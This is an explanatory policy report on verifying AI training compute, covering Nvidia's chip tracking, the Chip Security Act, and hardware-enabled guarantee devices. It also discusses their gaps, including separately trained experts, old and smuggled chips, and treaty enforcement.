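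According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), in November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in South-East Asia to enrol their chips in its tracking software if they wanted to be official partners. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million worldwide. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for companies that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

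Reports differ on how much Nvidia can see of its chips' locations. Jacobs wrote that the company could notice chips in forbidden regions, while Infobae reported that customers don't have to share locations with Nvidia or the US government by default. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is renting it. Nvidia has therefore begun asking cloud companies for assurances that restricted businesses won't use its chips remotely, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

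The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The text accepts several methods, including "periodic" on-site audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, because a warned owner can move the chips.

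The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's expansion of Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account, at least for customers who cooperate.

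According to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet voted on this one. A companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries. A regulator could not use either Fleet Intelligence or the location requirement to determine how much compute went into a model.

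### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a device that would do this. Their three-part study, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, calls it a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A small guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. An enclosure around both chips wipes their secret keys if someone tampers with it, and can also disable the AI chip permanently. The count would work as follows:

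1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its own AI chip performs.
2. When the chip sends a result to another chip, the processor attaches a signed receipt that lists the compute behind that result.
3. The receiving processor adds its own chip's work and keeps the sources separate, so that it doesn't count anything twice.
4. At the end of training, the receipts lead back from the finished weights to the random numbers at the start and give the total.
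5. The developer can prove that the total is below a limit without revealing the exact figure.

The processor could also enforce the limit by blocking any operation that would take a model over it. Only authorised parties could change the rules, and those parties could range from the chip's owner to a group of states.

A developer might cheat by passing off the results of an earlier run as outside data. Petrie and Aarne would have auditors check where the data came from, or make the developer wait before using it. They estimate that reaching 10^27 FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month wait between runs.

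With distillation, the receipts would also attach a record of the teacher model's training compute, which the European rules leave out, to any text the teacher wrote on tracked chips. Even a tiny student model trained on that text could then have a huge compute total, so regulators would still have to decide which parts of the record count towards a threshold.

Building the device into new chips would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to redesign the leading chips and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier training. If manufacturers had started at the end of 2026, the change would be complete between 2030 and 2034. Adding parts to existing servers would be quicker but easier to defeat. Ansari suggests that regulators could begin with the performance counters already inside H100s. These are the cheapest option but the easiest to cheat,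 because their designers built them to find faults.

### Telling one expert from a whole system

Petrie and colleagues identify a gap that matters directly for modular AI. If experts barely communicate, a chip has no straightforward way to tell whether the network it is training is a whole system or one expert in a larger one. They use the term "mixture of experts" for this case, but a model like DeepSeek-V3 wouldn't cause the problem, because the receipts from its single training run would add up. The gap concerns separately trained experts and composed systems, and its size depends on how the developer joins the parts:

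| How the developer joins the parts | What the receipts would show |
|---|---|
| Merges the weights on tracked chips | One total for all the parts |
| Trains the joined model further on tracked chips | One total for all the parts |
| Uses a router, or passes text between models outside the chips | A separate total for each model |
| Joins the weights on untracked chips | A separate total for each model before it leaves |

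FlexHEGs would therefore cover the methods that produce a single new model, as long as the work stays on tracked chips. This coverage includes the final stage of joint training that made Branch-Train-MiX competitive. FlexHEGs would miss a router that chooses between finished models and a group of agents that work together on a task.

Petrie and colleagues reply that developers could report basic facts about their training runs, including what each model is for. Regulators would then look for suspicious patterns, such as many similar runs at the same time. This would work better than ordinary self-reporting, because the receipts and compute accounting would make it hard to leave out a run. This scheme would probably catch a careless developer who trained 20 experts side by side in one data centre.

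A careful developer could avoid the pattern by training the experts one after another or dividing them among several companies. Experts trained on different subjects may not look similar, and they gain the most from being combined. Honest laboratories also train many similar models, so regulators would have to investigate many false alarms. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, trained over 400 models to measure a scaling law. No chip can check a model's stated purpose, and a developer might not decide to combine models until after training them.

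The reply also removes part of the appeal of flexHEGs, which are meant to let rival states verify a claim without trusting each other's officials or revealing their research. A regulator who judges the purpose of training runs from their descriptions needs both trust and information. Domestic regulators could work this way, since they can question a company and order tests of the joined system. But under a treaty, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as one system before either could accuse the other of cheating.

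Petrie and colleagues also suggest verifying that each input to a model comes from a human user, so that developers can't secretly feed one model's output to another. But ordinary AI agents pass text to one another all the time, so the rule would need broad exceptions.

Setting limits conservatively seems more practical. Petrie and colleagues think combining or fine-tuning released models is unlikely to add more capability than a tenfold increase in compute would. The small experiments on joined experts are consistent with that. A limit set ten times lower would allow for that gain but would also restrict many harmless models.

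### Privacy, cost and trust

A registry of who owns AI chips, combined with records of what they compute, could be used for surveillance. FlexHEGs would reduce this risk by reporting only that a total is below a limit, and a chip could blur its location by delaying its replies. The original idea went further, because chips would enforce rules without any authority knowing who owned them. Petrie and colleagues consider that infeasible for early versions, which would need physical inspections and therefore a registry. Asking developers to report the purpose of each model would reveal still more.

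The cost is uncertain because nobody has built the full device. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate 1% to 2% of extra cost in ordinary use and 5% if regulation required it. For the big American cloud companies, 5% of projected infrastructure spending in 2026 would be about $38 billion. A government that expects AI to be as dangerous as nuclear weapons might consider this cheap, but it is expensive if the device only improves record-keeping.

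Distrust may be a bigger obstacle than cost. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain backdoors, which the company denies. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose publishing the designs and letting rival states supply separate guarantee processors. A chip would run only if the processors agreed. They suggest this duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%.

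Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, their chance of catching at least one of n compromised devices would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

The chance of detection is 63% for 1,000 compromised devices but only about 10% for 100. A hundred H100s could exceed the 10^24 FLOP cap in Scher and colleagues' treaty within a year, so enforcing a cap that low would require much more sampling.

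Licences raise a different worry, because whoever issues them can shut down other people's computers. A treaty could require several states to sign each licence, or guarantee that chips always run some basic tasks. It could also use the devices only to verify claims, not to block anything. States would then have to punish cheating by political means, which would protect less against a state willing to accept the punishment.

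### Chips outside the count

Chips already sold are the most immediate gap in tracking. Barnett considers them considerably harder to track than new production, and smuggled chips may have no sales records. States that expect a ban might also stockpile chips before it begins. Old chips eventually become too slow for frontier training, but better algorithms let developers use them to reach capabilities that once needed newer hardware.

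The same progress makes small clusters dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month and 10^26 in 11 months. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, about 170 H100s could match those 10,000 after 3.7 years, the shortest time Petrie and Aarne give for flexHEGs to displace older chips. After 7.9 years, their longest estimate, two H100s would be enough. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that flexHEGs could arrive too late to control today's frontier capabilities, even if they still covered the largest new models.

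A state can also refuse inspection, especially of military data centres. Barnett thinks other governments could manage a few such states through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, unless those states held many chips. If governments accepted inspectors but distrusted the monitoring devices, they could switch chips off and let rivals confirm it, but they would lose the chips' economic benefits.

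A simple game-theory model by Petrie and colleagues suggests that an agreement between states could be stable if they detected cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the race at or below 75%. The states would also have to believe that an uncoordinated race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and not value victory far above the existing balance of power. Early detection is realistic while a dangerous model needs a data centre visible from space, but much less realistic once a few hundred hidden chips are enough.
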